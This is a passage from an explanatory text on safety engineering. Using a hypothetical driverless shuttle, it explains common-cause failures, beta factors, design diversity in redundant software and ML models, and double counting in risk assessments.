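A more demanding test would give a model the design documents for a system as they stood before an accident, and check whether its list of hazards included the one that later caused harm. The accident would have to be absent from the model's training data, or the model might recall it. Experts would also have to review the entries that no human team had listed, and count the real hazards, the repeats and the nonsense.

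The tool needs its own hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool for safety analysis and to the people and software around it. The paper identifies hazards such as an unlogged call to the model, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report released with unresolved validation errors. Any of these could leave a hazard off the list even if the model could have found it.

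## How can safeguards that look independent fail together?

The shuttle's developer multiplied the failure rates of the two brakes as if the brakes failed independently. If one brake failure in twenty had a cause that disabled both, the figure in the third row of the risk table would be about fifty times larger.

### Common causes and common modes

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-cause failure by its shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever lets the cause reach more than one component. Suppose a technician fills both of the shuttle's brakes with the wrong fluid. The wrong fluid is the cause, and the coupling is that one person services both brakes on the same morning. The developer could address the cause by testing the fluid, or the coupling by having someone else service the backup brake a week later.

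A common-mode failure is two or more parts failing in the same way. Engineers often use the term as a synonym for "common-cause failure", and the wrong fluid in both brakes would fit both terms if it left each brake too weak. But a flood could short-circuit the main brake's controller and rust the backup's cable, so one cause would make the brakes fail in different ways. An engineer who looked only for identical failures would miss the flood, although it too would make it wrong to multiply the brakes' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

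Dependence between safeguards has several sources:

| Source | How it could affect both brakes |
|---|---|
| Shared parts and power | Both controllers draw on one battery |
| Shared environment | Salt water from winter roads corrodes both actuators |
| Shared design or training data | Both controllers run the same faulty software, or both obstacle detectors learned from the same images |
| Shared maintenance and people | One technician makes the same mistake twice |
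| One failure loading another | The main brake fails, and the backup overheats because it has to stop the shuttle alone |

A shared battery is the easiest of these to handle because it appears on the wiring diagram. Engineers call the last entry a cascading failure. The first failure causes the second, so the two do not strictly share a cause, but the developer's multiplication is still wrong because, as in the other entries, the failures are not independent.

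Safeguards of different kinds, such as a sensor and a brake, can also depend on each other even if they share no parts. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. In one of its examples, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so the vehicle tends to see obstacles late when it needs longest to stop. An analyst who modelled rain and road grip separately could underestimate the risk of a collision.

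### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put shared causes into the calculation is to assume that a fixed fraction of each component's failures also takes out its redundant twin. This fraction is the beta factor, b. If Q is the probability that one brake fails on demand, then bQ is the probability of a shared failure, and (1 − b)Q is the probability that a brake fails for reasons of its own. Both brakes fail if the shared cause occurs, or if each fails separately:

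P(both fail) = bQ + ((1 − b)Q)²

For the shuttle, Q is 0.001. Suppose that b is 0.05:

P(both fail) = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

f₃ = 0.1 per hour × 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The developer originally estimated this scenario at 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the smallest figure in the table. The scenario now makes up 88% of the total, which has risen from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At that rate, the fleet of 100 shuttles would have about three harmful events a year, while the developer had predicted one every two and a half years.

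| Beta factor | Both brakes fail, per demand | Third scenario, per hour | Total risk, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.05 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.4 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

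A beta of 0.001 makes the third scenario twice as likely. The more reliable each brake is, the smaller the beta needed to make the calculation wrong, because independent double failures become rare much faster than shared ones. Once beta is well above Q, the pair fails roughly beta times as often as a single brake. With a beta of 0.05, the backup cuts the risk by a factor of about 20, instead of the 1,000 the developer claimed.

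A third identical brake would hardly help. In this model, a shared cause disables every brake, so the term bQ stays at 0.00005 however many brakes the developer installs. This assumption is too pessimistic for causes that disable only two of three brakes, and engineers have more detailed models for larger groups.

### Values from operating records

Engineers estimate beta by counting how many past failures on record disabled more than one component. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, quotes a 1981 review with data for betas between 0.07 and 0.4. He also repeats its example of a three-component system that needs two working components. To keep the system's failure probability below 1 in 1,000, each component may fail 18 times in 1,000 if failures are independent, but only about 5 times in 1,000 with realistic common-cause failures. The lower limit corresponds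 to a beta of just under 0.2.

Littlewood describes the data as scanty, and they are now more than forty years old. More recent data come from American nuclear power plants. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, drawing on the event reports that plants must file and on industry records of equipment failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives estimates from data up to 2020. According to the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, the update uses the most recent 15 years of data so that the results reflect current performance.

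The laboratory publishes its results as alpha factors and as multiple Greek letter parameters instead of a single beta for everything. Both models distinguish failures of two components from failures of three or more. An alpha factor is the fraction of failure events that involve a given number of components. Suppose records for a type of paired pump contain 100 failure events, of which 97 disabled one pump and three disabled both. The alpha factor for double failures is 0.03. But those events include 103 pump failures, six of them in double failures, so beta is 6/103, or 0.058. An analyst who used the alpha factor in place of beta would understate the dependence by almost half.

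A developer of driverless shuttles cannot find its brakes in these tables. It can borrow a value from another industry, but over the range Littlewood quotes, the result for the third scenario varies from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Early operation would do little to narrow that range because double failures are so rare. Idaho National Laboratory publishes generic starting estimates for alpha factors in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, but these too come from nuclear experience.

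Beta may also change as components improve, because, as Littlewood points out, work on a component's reliability may remove mostly faults peculiar to one channel. Suppose the shuttle's engineers halve each brake's failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005, without touching any shared cause. The probability of a shared failure is still 0.00005, so beta has doubled to 0.1 and the pair is almost exactly as dangerous as before. A developer that assumed beta was still 0.05 would claim to have halved the risk. Littlewood found little hard evidence about whether beta is closer to staying constant or to rising in this way.

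If both brake controllers run identical programs and receive identical inputs, a design fault will normally make both fail, so the second controller protects only against hardware failures. Shorthill and colleagues adapt the beta factor to software in digital control systems, emphasizing software-specific attributes. A more common response is to have a different team write each program, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes.

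### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that programs developed separately do not generally fail independently, even when the teams never communicate. Different programmers might write many different programs to the same specification. For any input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those possible programs that would get it wrong. θ is close to zero for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

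If a developer picks two programs at random, the chance that both get a particular input wrong is θ(x) × θ(x). On that one input, their failures are independent. To find how often both fail in use, the developer has to average over all the inputs the system will meet, giving more weight to those that occur more often:

P(one program fails) = mean of θ

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

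The first term on the right is the answer if we assume independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. The same inequality made the capture-recapture estimate of missing hazards too low.

Suppose the shuttle has two separately developed obstacle detectors. Each fails on 10% of trips in dense fog and never fails otherwise, and dense fog affects 1% of trips. Each detector then fails on 0.1% of all trips, or one in 1,000. Multiplying gives one double failure in a million trips. But both detectors face the same fog, and on foggy trips they fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Since 1% of trips are foggy, the true figure is:

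P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000

The probability that both detectors fail on the same trip is 10⁻⁴. The square of the mean failure probability contributes 10⁻⁶ of this, and the variance between trips contributes the remaining 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. The detectors fail only in fog, so if the first has failed, the trip must be foggy and the second has a 10% chance of failing. A trial held entirely in clear summer weather would record no failures by either detector.

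Littlewood describes a similar model for hardware, which Hughes published in 1987. It uses operating environments instead of inputs, and these can include the maintenance policy as well as the weather. If one of two adjacent emergency cooling pumps of the same type fails to start, that suggests conditions are hard on pumps of this type, so the other is more likely to fail too. At worst, every pump fails in 10% of environments and none fails in the rest, so a second pump brings no benefit.

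Adding programs and taking a majority vote helps only with inputs that most programs handle correctly. If 10% of possible programs get an input wrong, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. If 60% get it wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%, so each extra pair of programs makes a wrong result more likely.

### Making the programs different on purpose

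Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every program comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ₁ and θ₂, and the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if each method is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then fails together less often than two independent programs would. In the fog example, suppose the developer replaces one detector with a radar-based design that also fails on 10% of its hard trips, which again make up 1% of all trips.

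| Trips that are hard for the second detector | Both fail |
|---|---|
| The same foggy trips | 1 in 10,000 |
| Other trips, unrelated to fog | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Only trips without fog | Never |

Littlewood later proved the equivalent result for hardware. These results show what is possible, but a developer who wants to claim the benefit has to know where each design is weak. For sensors, physics gives some guidance, since fog scatters light much more than it scatters radar waves. For two programs, the developer may have no way to know the weaknesses in advance. The teams writing them also usually work from the same specification. If it omits an uncommon road sign, as in the ISO example, using different programming languages and algorithms will not help either program respond to that sign.

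### An experiment with 27 programs

In the mid-1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports their experiment on a technique in which several teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority output. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide whether to launch a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test inputs before the experimenters ran it on a million more, chosen to resemble real use.

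The programs were fairly reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 0.9% of inputs. But several often failed together, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently at the 99% confidence level. A later NASA experiment with four universities also found that failures were not independent. The first four rows below come from Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The last row is an approximation, calculated as three times the square of the average failure rate.

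| | Knight and Leveson | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 20 |
| Inputs in simulated use | 1,000,000 | 921,000 |
| Average failure rate of one program | 0.0007 | 0.006 |
| Average failure rate of three programs with a vote | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Rate for three programs if failures were independent | 0.0000015 | 0.00011 |

With voting, three programs failed about 18 times less often than one in the first experiment and 30 times less often in the second. But they still failed more than 20 times as often as independence would predict in the first experiment, and about twice as often in the second. Both experiments found dependence, but its strength differed widely. Littlewood adds that the averages hide a lot of variation, because the result for any one system depends on which three of the 27 programs the developer chooses.

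Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of the technique, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that a six-page specification for a small program left little room for different designs. In their own study, programmers worked in pairs under stricter rules on communication. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only two were identical to each other.

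Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults cannot test whether failures are independent. In their own programs, faults in unrelated sections of code had caused failures on the same inputs. The critics' study had not tested independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left less room for different designs. In response to the criticism that the programmers were amateurs, they noted that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as one by a student with none. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the NASA group that confirmed the result.

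Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the main point, because the critics offered no statistical test in which independence was not rejected. But small student programs are weak evidence of the size of the effect in an aircraft or a shuttle, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that the independence assumption is not tenable and that the actual dependence is hard to measure. Cai, Lyu (one of the critics) and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

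### Shared mistakes in machine-learning models

A developer can now train a second neural network to check the first, which costs much less than hiring a second team. But the two networks may learn from much the same data and so do badly on the same inputs. Language models are convenient for studying this because researchers can put the same questions to hundreds of them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, it was 42%, compared with 13% for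 random choice.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture, and each of these added seven or eight percentage points on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and architectures, so a developer who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones may get fewer failures but stronger dependence between the models. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, so a buyer who wanted independent suppliers could easily have picked both.

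Kim and colleagues' percentages measure how often two answers match when both are wrong, so they are not beta factors, which depend on how often two components fail at the same time. Matching answers matter because a system that compares two outputs can stop safely when they differ. If both detectors wrongly report an empty road, the comparison raises no alarm. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines how often models fail together with how often their wrong answers match. Of the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it counts the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

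More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reported that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gives no way to tell which. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors. Weaker models could also have lowered it, but shared errors must account for much of the shortfall, because if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

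High confidence does not rule out a shared mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same difficult science questions several times and treated consistent answers as a sign of confidence. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong, and when models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to do so consistently. The sample is small, at least one comparison was not statistically significant, and some questions may have been faulty. None of these studies involved cameras or vehicles, so their percentages do not apply to the shuttle. They still give a developer good reason to measure how much two networks' failures overlap before multiplying their failure rates.

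Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that AI developers increasingly rely on layers of protection, each meant to work if the others fail. If ten layers each failed 10% of the time, they would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques that take the fewest resources to add to current systems shared nearly all their weaknesses, while some that take more resources or are less developed had different weaknesses.

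This exploratory analysis consists of judgements about how each technique works. Two techniques that share a weakness will not necessarily fail at the same time, and the table contains no probabilities for calculating a joint failure rate. The table is more useful as a list of dependencies to investigate, much as an engineer would want to know that two brakes share a battery before estimating how often the battery fails.

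### How engineers search for dependence

ISO 26262, the vehicle standard for malfunctions, calls for a dependent-failure analysis wherever a design relies on two elements being independent. Engineers usually start from the fault tree or the system diagram and pick out those elements, such as the shuttle's two brakes. They then work through the ways in which the elements could be connected:

- a common power supply, clock or other resource
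- a common source of information, such as one speed sensor
- heat, water, vibration or electrical interference that reaches both
- identical components, or the same development, manufacturing or maintenance process
- communication between the two, or an interface that nobody intended

For each plausible connection, the engineers decide whether one event could make both elements fail. If so, they separate the elements, change one of the designs or add a way of detecting the problem, and then check that the fix works. The analysis covers cascading failures as well as common causes. It mainly produces an argument that the elements are sufficiently independent, and does not usually supply a beta factor.

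ARP4761A, the recommended practice for assessing the safety of civil aircraft, includes several methods for finding ways that safeguards could fail together. A zonal safety analysis examines each physical area of the aircraft, including how equipment is installed and what lies next to it. A particular risks analysis traces the damage from an event such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or a fire through all the systems in its path. In a common mode analysis, engineers check whether the failures under each AND gate in a fault tree are independent, considering design, manufacture, installation and maintenance. The practice also includes a method for tracing cascading effects.

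Zonal analysis can find problems that a fault tree hides. A fault tree shows which failures combine but not where the parts are, so two separate hydraulic lines look independent in the tree even if they run side by side past the same tyre. The shuttle's developer could adopt the method and discover that both brake cables pass through one wheel arch. Neither practice can guarantee that its users will think of every connection, and both concentrate on equipment failures, so users can easily overlook fog that defeats two working detectors.

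Werling and colleagues see a serious weakness in ISO 26262 for automated driving. The standard expects engineers to correct every error they find, but a system that detects pedestrians will always miss a few, and there is no single fault to correct. They add a "dependent performance analysis" to find conditions that make several parts of the system perform badly at once.

In one of their simplified examples, a vehicle brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. The sensors are a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the system will miss about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000, and showing this by testing the complete vehicle would take about 100 times as many encounters. But if 5% of the average sensor's misses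 came from a condition that blinded all three, the system's miss rate would be about ten times higher, and the 1,000 encounters would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case.

To find these conditions, sensor specialists list factors that might matter, such as rainfall, speed and the angle of another vehicle. They vary these factors on a test track and record how far away each sensor detects an obstacle. Werling and colleagues advise keeping even a weak factor in the analysis if it affects several redundant parts, since a small effect on each can have a large effect on their joint failure rate. Engineers then build a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable. Rain has arrows to both detection distance and road grip, so a simulation produces short detection distance and poor grip together as often as they would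 occur.

The design of the tests matters as much as their number. In another example, with simulated data, a team changes four factors one at a time over 100 tests and wrongly concludes that the other vehicle's angle has no effect, because the team varied the angle only at low speed, where its effect cancels out. The effect appears when the team tries all 16 combinations of high and low values in 96 tests. Ten factors would have 1,024 combinations, so engineers use their judgement to leave some out, and they may leave out the one that would have shown two sensors failing together.

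## What happens when a safeguard, an accident or a dependency is counted twice?

When engineers find a dependency, such as a cause that two safeguards share, they have to enter it in the risk calculation exactly once. Double counting means counting the same safeguard, accident scenario, dependency or piece of evidence more than once. Counting a safeguard twice makes the risk look too low, while counting an accident scenario or a dependency twice makes it look too high. Counting the same evidence twice leaves the risk figure unchanged but gives people too much confidence in it.

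### A safeguard credited twice

Suppose the shuttle's two brakes draw on one power supply. Each brake still fails once in 1,000 demands, a probability of 0.001, and loss of the supply (S) accounts for 0.0002 of that. The remaining 0.0008 comes from faults in the brake itself, A for the main brake and B for the backup. The main brake fails if S or A occurs, and the backup fails if S or B occurs. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.001 gives one double failure in a million demands, but the correct combination is:

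(S or A) and (S or B) = S or (S and B) or (A and S) or (A and B) = S or (A and B)

"S and S" becomes plain S, because losing the supply once disables both brakes. The two middle terms drop out because neither is a minimal cut set. Engineers call this step Boolean reduction. It gives:

P(both fail) ≈ 0.0002 + 0.0008 × 0.0008 ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁴

That is 200 times the developer's figure. Multiplication treats the one supply as two that would both have to fail, which has a probability of only 4 × 10⁻⁸. The developer therefore takes credit for the supply's reliability twice, once in each brake. Fault-tree software normally does the reduction, but only if the analyst gives the supply the same name under both brakes. If one engineer enters "24-volt supply lost" and another enters "battery failure", the software will multiply their probabilities as if they were separate events.

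Process engineers often use a simpler method, layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst takes one starting event, such as a gauge failing while a tank fills, and multiplies its yearly frequency by the failure probability of each protection layer. The analyst can also multiply by the probability that the vapour ignites or that somebody is nearby. A safeguard gets credit as a layer only if it is independent. According to the consultancy Primatech, it must not depend on the starting event or its consequences, on any component of a layer that already has credit, or on whatever made another layer fail. Analysts also limit the credit for a plant's ordinary control system, which can easily appear in several layers. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* describes a maximum risk reduction factor of ten and a limit of two credited items per scenario.

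Companies have not always followed these rules. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the British safety regulator commissioned a review of 15 LOPA studies of overfilled storage tanks. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) found that one study counted an automatic tank gauge as both a starting event and a protection layer. Many others failed to show that their layers were independent, often because the same level sensor or controller appeared in more than one layer.

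At one site, the study assumed that an operator watching the transfer would catch nine out of ten deliveries with too much fuel. It then counted operators monitoring the level gauges as a protection layer with a failure probability of 0.19. Chambers and colleagues suspected double counting. If both entries describe the same person watching the same gauge, the second makes the calculated frequency about five times too low. Even before applying that layer, the study estimated that this starting event would occur about once in 700,000 years for ethanol deliveries.

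Studies also credited low staffing twice, once as a reason nobody would be in the danger area and again as a reason a fire was unlikely to kill anyone. The probability of death should be calculated as if someone is present, because the first factor already covers the chance that nobody is. Chambers and colleagues worked from the companies' documents and warned that some of their own comments might be wrong. Their findings date from 2009, so they are better evidence of how the error arises than of how common it is now.

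The strict remedy is to give no credit to a layer that shares anything with another. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* points out that this can be too pessimistic, and that assuming independence can be too optimistic. For the shuttle, ignoring the backup brake gives a failure probability of 10⁻³, which is five times too high, while multiplying the two brakes' failure probabilities gives a figure 200 times too low. A fault tree avoids both errors. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) uses one to examine layers that are "almost" independent, such as two that share an electricity supply or could burn in the same fire. Alijagic (2025) extends the calculation to set reliability targets for layers with shared components.

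### Repeated credit in drone risk assessments

SORA, a method for assessing drone flights, uses risk classes instead of multiplying probabilities, but counting the same mitigation twice could still make a flight look too safe. The method comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Under *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), the operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people living or gathering below, then lowers it for mitigations such as a parachute. Lowering the class by one point represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk, so taking an extra point for a mitigation already credited would understate the risk about tenfold.

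The order of the steps prevents some double counting. The initial class includes no credit for mitigations, and the operator must enter the drone's maximum possible speed, even if the planned flight is slower. A speed limit can therefore be credited only in the later step. UK CAA's *Annex B*, the British aviation regulator's version of the rules on these mitigations, also prevents the class from falling below the value for an area closed to the public, however many mitigations the operator claims.

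One device can still serve two steps. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that the function that ends a flight to keep a drone within its permitted area may also trigger the device that softens its impact. This is acceptable if the operator accounts for the connection. But if a flight computer failure both sends the drone off course and prevents the parachute from opening, a reliability figure from tests on a fully working drone will be too optimistic. EASA's *Means of compliance for mitigation means M2 adopted* calls for evidence that the mitigation works reliably "in the event of a loss of control", which is the right condition to test. JARUS also recommends examining common-mode failures when several drones fly together, as in a light show. The same check would be useful for a single drone whose safeguards share a battery.

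### An accident in two rows

The first two rows of the shuttle's risk table cover pulling out in front of an undetected vehicle, at 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and moving off while a passenger is boarding, at 3 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose the shuttle sometimes does both at once, leaving a stop with a passenger on the step and driving into the path of a van. If these accidents have a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the developer has included them in both rows, the rows add up to 7 × 10⁻⁷. The true frequency is:

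(4 + 3 − 2) × 10⁻⁷ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is the inclusion-exclusion rule. For three rows, where f is a frequency, it becomes:

f(A or B or C) = f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(A and B) − f(A and C) − f(B and C) + f(A and B and C)

If an accident belongs to all three rows, the first three terms count it three times, the next three subtract it three times, and the last adds it back once.

The 0.19 in the fuel-tank study came from the same rule. The layer failed if either the gauge or the operator failed, each with a probability of 0.1, so the study calculated 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01. The overlap of 0.01 is small because the study assumed that the two failures coincide only by chance. The overlap is much larger in the shuttle's table, where the two rows share accidents.

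A duplicate also distorts priorities. Suppose better sensors would prevent every accident in the first row, and a lock that holds the shuttle still while its doors are open would prevent every accident in the second. Going by the table, the lock would prevent 3 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. If the developer has already fitted the sensors, it prevents only 1 × 10⁻⁷, because the sensors already prevent the accidents that appear in both rows. The table therefore makes the lock look three times as valuable as it is. The lock would be overvalued just as much if the table had dozens more rows and a total of 100 × 10⁻⁷, but the total would be only 2% too high, so a reviewer who checked only the total would see little reason to worry.

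Hazard tables for automated vehicles often refer to one another, so duplicates are easy to create. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives the example of an airbag. One table covers the airbag's failures, including failure to inflate in a collision, and another covers collisions. The harm from failure to inflate is the harm from a crash without an airbag, so an analyst who adds the two tables could count that crash twice.

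The developer can avoid this by assigning each accident to exactly one row, as the quantitative risk norm does with mutually exclusive incident classes. The developer also has to decide whether to count harmful events or injured people. If one event hurts both the boarding passenger and the van's driver, a table of injuries should include both people.

### A shared cause entered twice

After adding the power supply to the fault tree, the developer might use a beta factor to cover any shared causes that the tree leaves out. Suppose the developer borrows a beta of 0.05 from operating records that already include power failures:

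P(both fail) ≈ 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.0008 × 0.0008 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

If power failures caused all the double failures in the records, the correct answer is still 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, and the estimate is about 25% too high. If they caused three-fifths of them, the developer should count only the other two-fifths in beta, which makes beta 0.02 and the answer 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. To make that correction, the developer needs records that give the cause of each failure, not just a single beta value from a published table.

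In the fault tree, the power supply causes 20% of each brake's failures, but in the records, all shared causes together account for only 5% of failures. The equipment in the records must have differed from the shuttle's in some important way, so even the corrected beta may not apply to the shuttle.

Overstating the risk can hide the best improvement. Suppose the developer considers giving each brake its own power supply. With the beta factor still included, the chance of a double failure appears to fall from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a fivefold improvement. If power was the only shared cause, the chance would actually fall from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, a 200-fold improvement. A developer who saw only the first comparison might decide that a second supply was not worth the cost.

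### The same evidence behind two arguments

Some safety cases support one claim with two lines of argument, or legs, in case one is weak. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two legs. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much confidence a second leg adds. If two independent legs each give 90% confidence, together they give 99%, because their 10% doubts multiply to 1%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think real legs are unlikely to be independent.

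In their example, each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. Even if its assumptions are true, the evidence leaves a 10% doubt about the claim. They cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, so the total doubt from one leg is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, and confidence is 81%. With two legs, the result depends on r, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If two sound legs count for no more than one:

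doubt = 0.1 × (1 − r) + r

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false (r) | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.01, as if the assumptions were independent | 89.1% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% |
| 0.1, because they are always false together | 81% |

In the last row, the second leg adds nothing. The 90% ceiling comes from the cautious assumption that the claim could be false even when both legs are sound. If two sound legs made the claim certain, independent assumptions would give 97.2%, though Bloomfield and Littlewood think that may be too optimistic.

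The shuttle's developer could easily end up in the last row. Suppose one leg uses 100,000 hours of simulated driving to show that collisions are rare. The other uses the obstacle detector's performance in the same simulator to show that it works in fog. If the simulated fog is too thin, both legs fail. A developer might also use 50,000 test miles without a collision as evidence of a low collision rate, and then cite the absence of new hazards in those miles as evidence that the hazard list is complete. If the test route avoided the Saturday market, neither argument covers it.

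Legs sometimes share evidence by design, as in the cases Bloomfield and Littlewood mention where separate teams analyse exactly the same material. This can catch a mistake by one team, but it gives no protection if the material is wrong. Methods for calculating confidence can hide this problem. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) uses the term "alternative" for arguments that each support a claim independently, such as testing and mathematical verification. An analyst who applied that label to two legs that rely on the same simulator would overstate the confidence they provide.

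Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model of an argument with two legs. One leg is a series of tests without a failure, and the other is a check that the software meets its specification. The testing leg depends on the oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct, and the verification leg depends on the specification. If the engineers have misunderstood what the system should do, both the oracle and the specification could be wrong.

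In one of their examples, the claim is that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt. If the legs were independent, multiplying the doubts would give 1.4%, but the model gives 4.5%, about three times as much. The second leg still removes almost two-thirds of the doubt left by the first.

The overlap between errors can matter even more. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, the doubt left by both legs is 0.022%. If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is wrong, the doubt is 9.8%, about 440 times as high, even though the test results and verification outcome are the same.

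Good test results can even reduce confidence in a claim. Littlewood and Wright found a set of starting beliefs under which 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%. A perfect record could mean that the system is excellent or that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, misses failures. Here the probability of a faulty oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright found the example by searching numerically for such cases, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold such beliefs. If a simulator for the shuttle never records a collision, the developer should check that it is able to record one.

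*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a newer method of calculating confidence that uses the way a safety case divides its claims. Whichever method a developer chooses, it makes sense to first trace each leg of the argument back to its data, tools and people, and look for anything both legs share.

### Do the errors cancel out?

Some kinds of double counting raise the risk figure and others lower it, but they are unlikely to roughly cancel because the errors differ so much in size. An analyst who enters the same accident or shared cause twice at the same frequency doubles its contribution. Crediting a safeguard twice multiplies the result by a small failure probability an extra time, which can make the result hundreds of times too low.

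The shuttle's table could contain both errors:

| | Developer's figure, per hour | Corrected figure, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios 1 and 2, with shared accidents | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Scenario 3, with a shared power supply | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 201 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Total** | **8 × 10⁻⁷** | **206 × 10⁻⁷** |

The duplicate accidents offset only 1% of the risk missing from the third scenario, and the true total is about 26 times the developer's.

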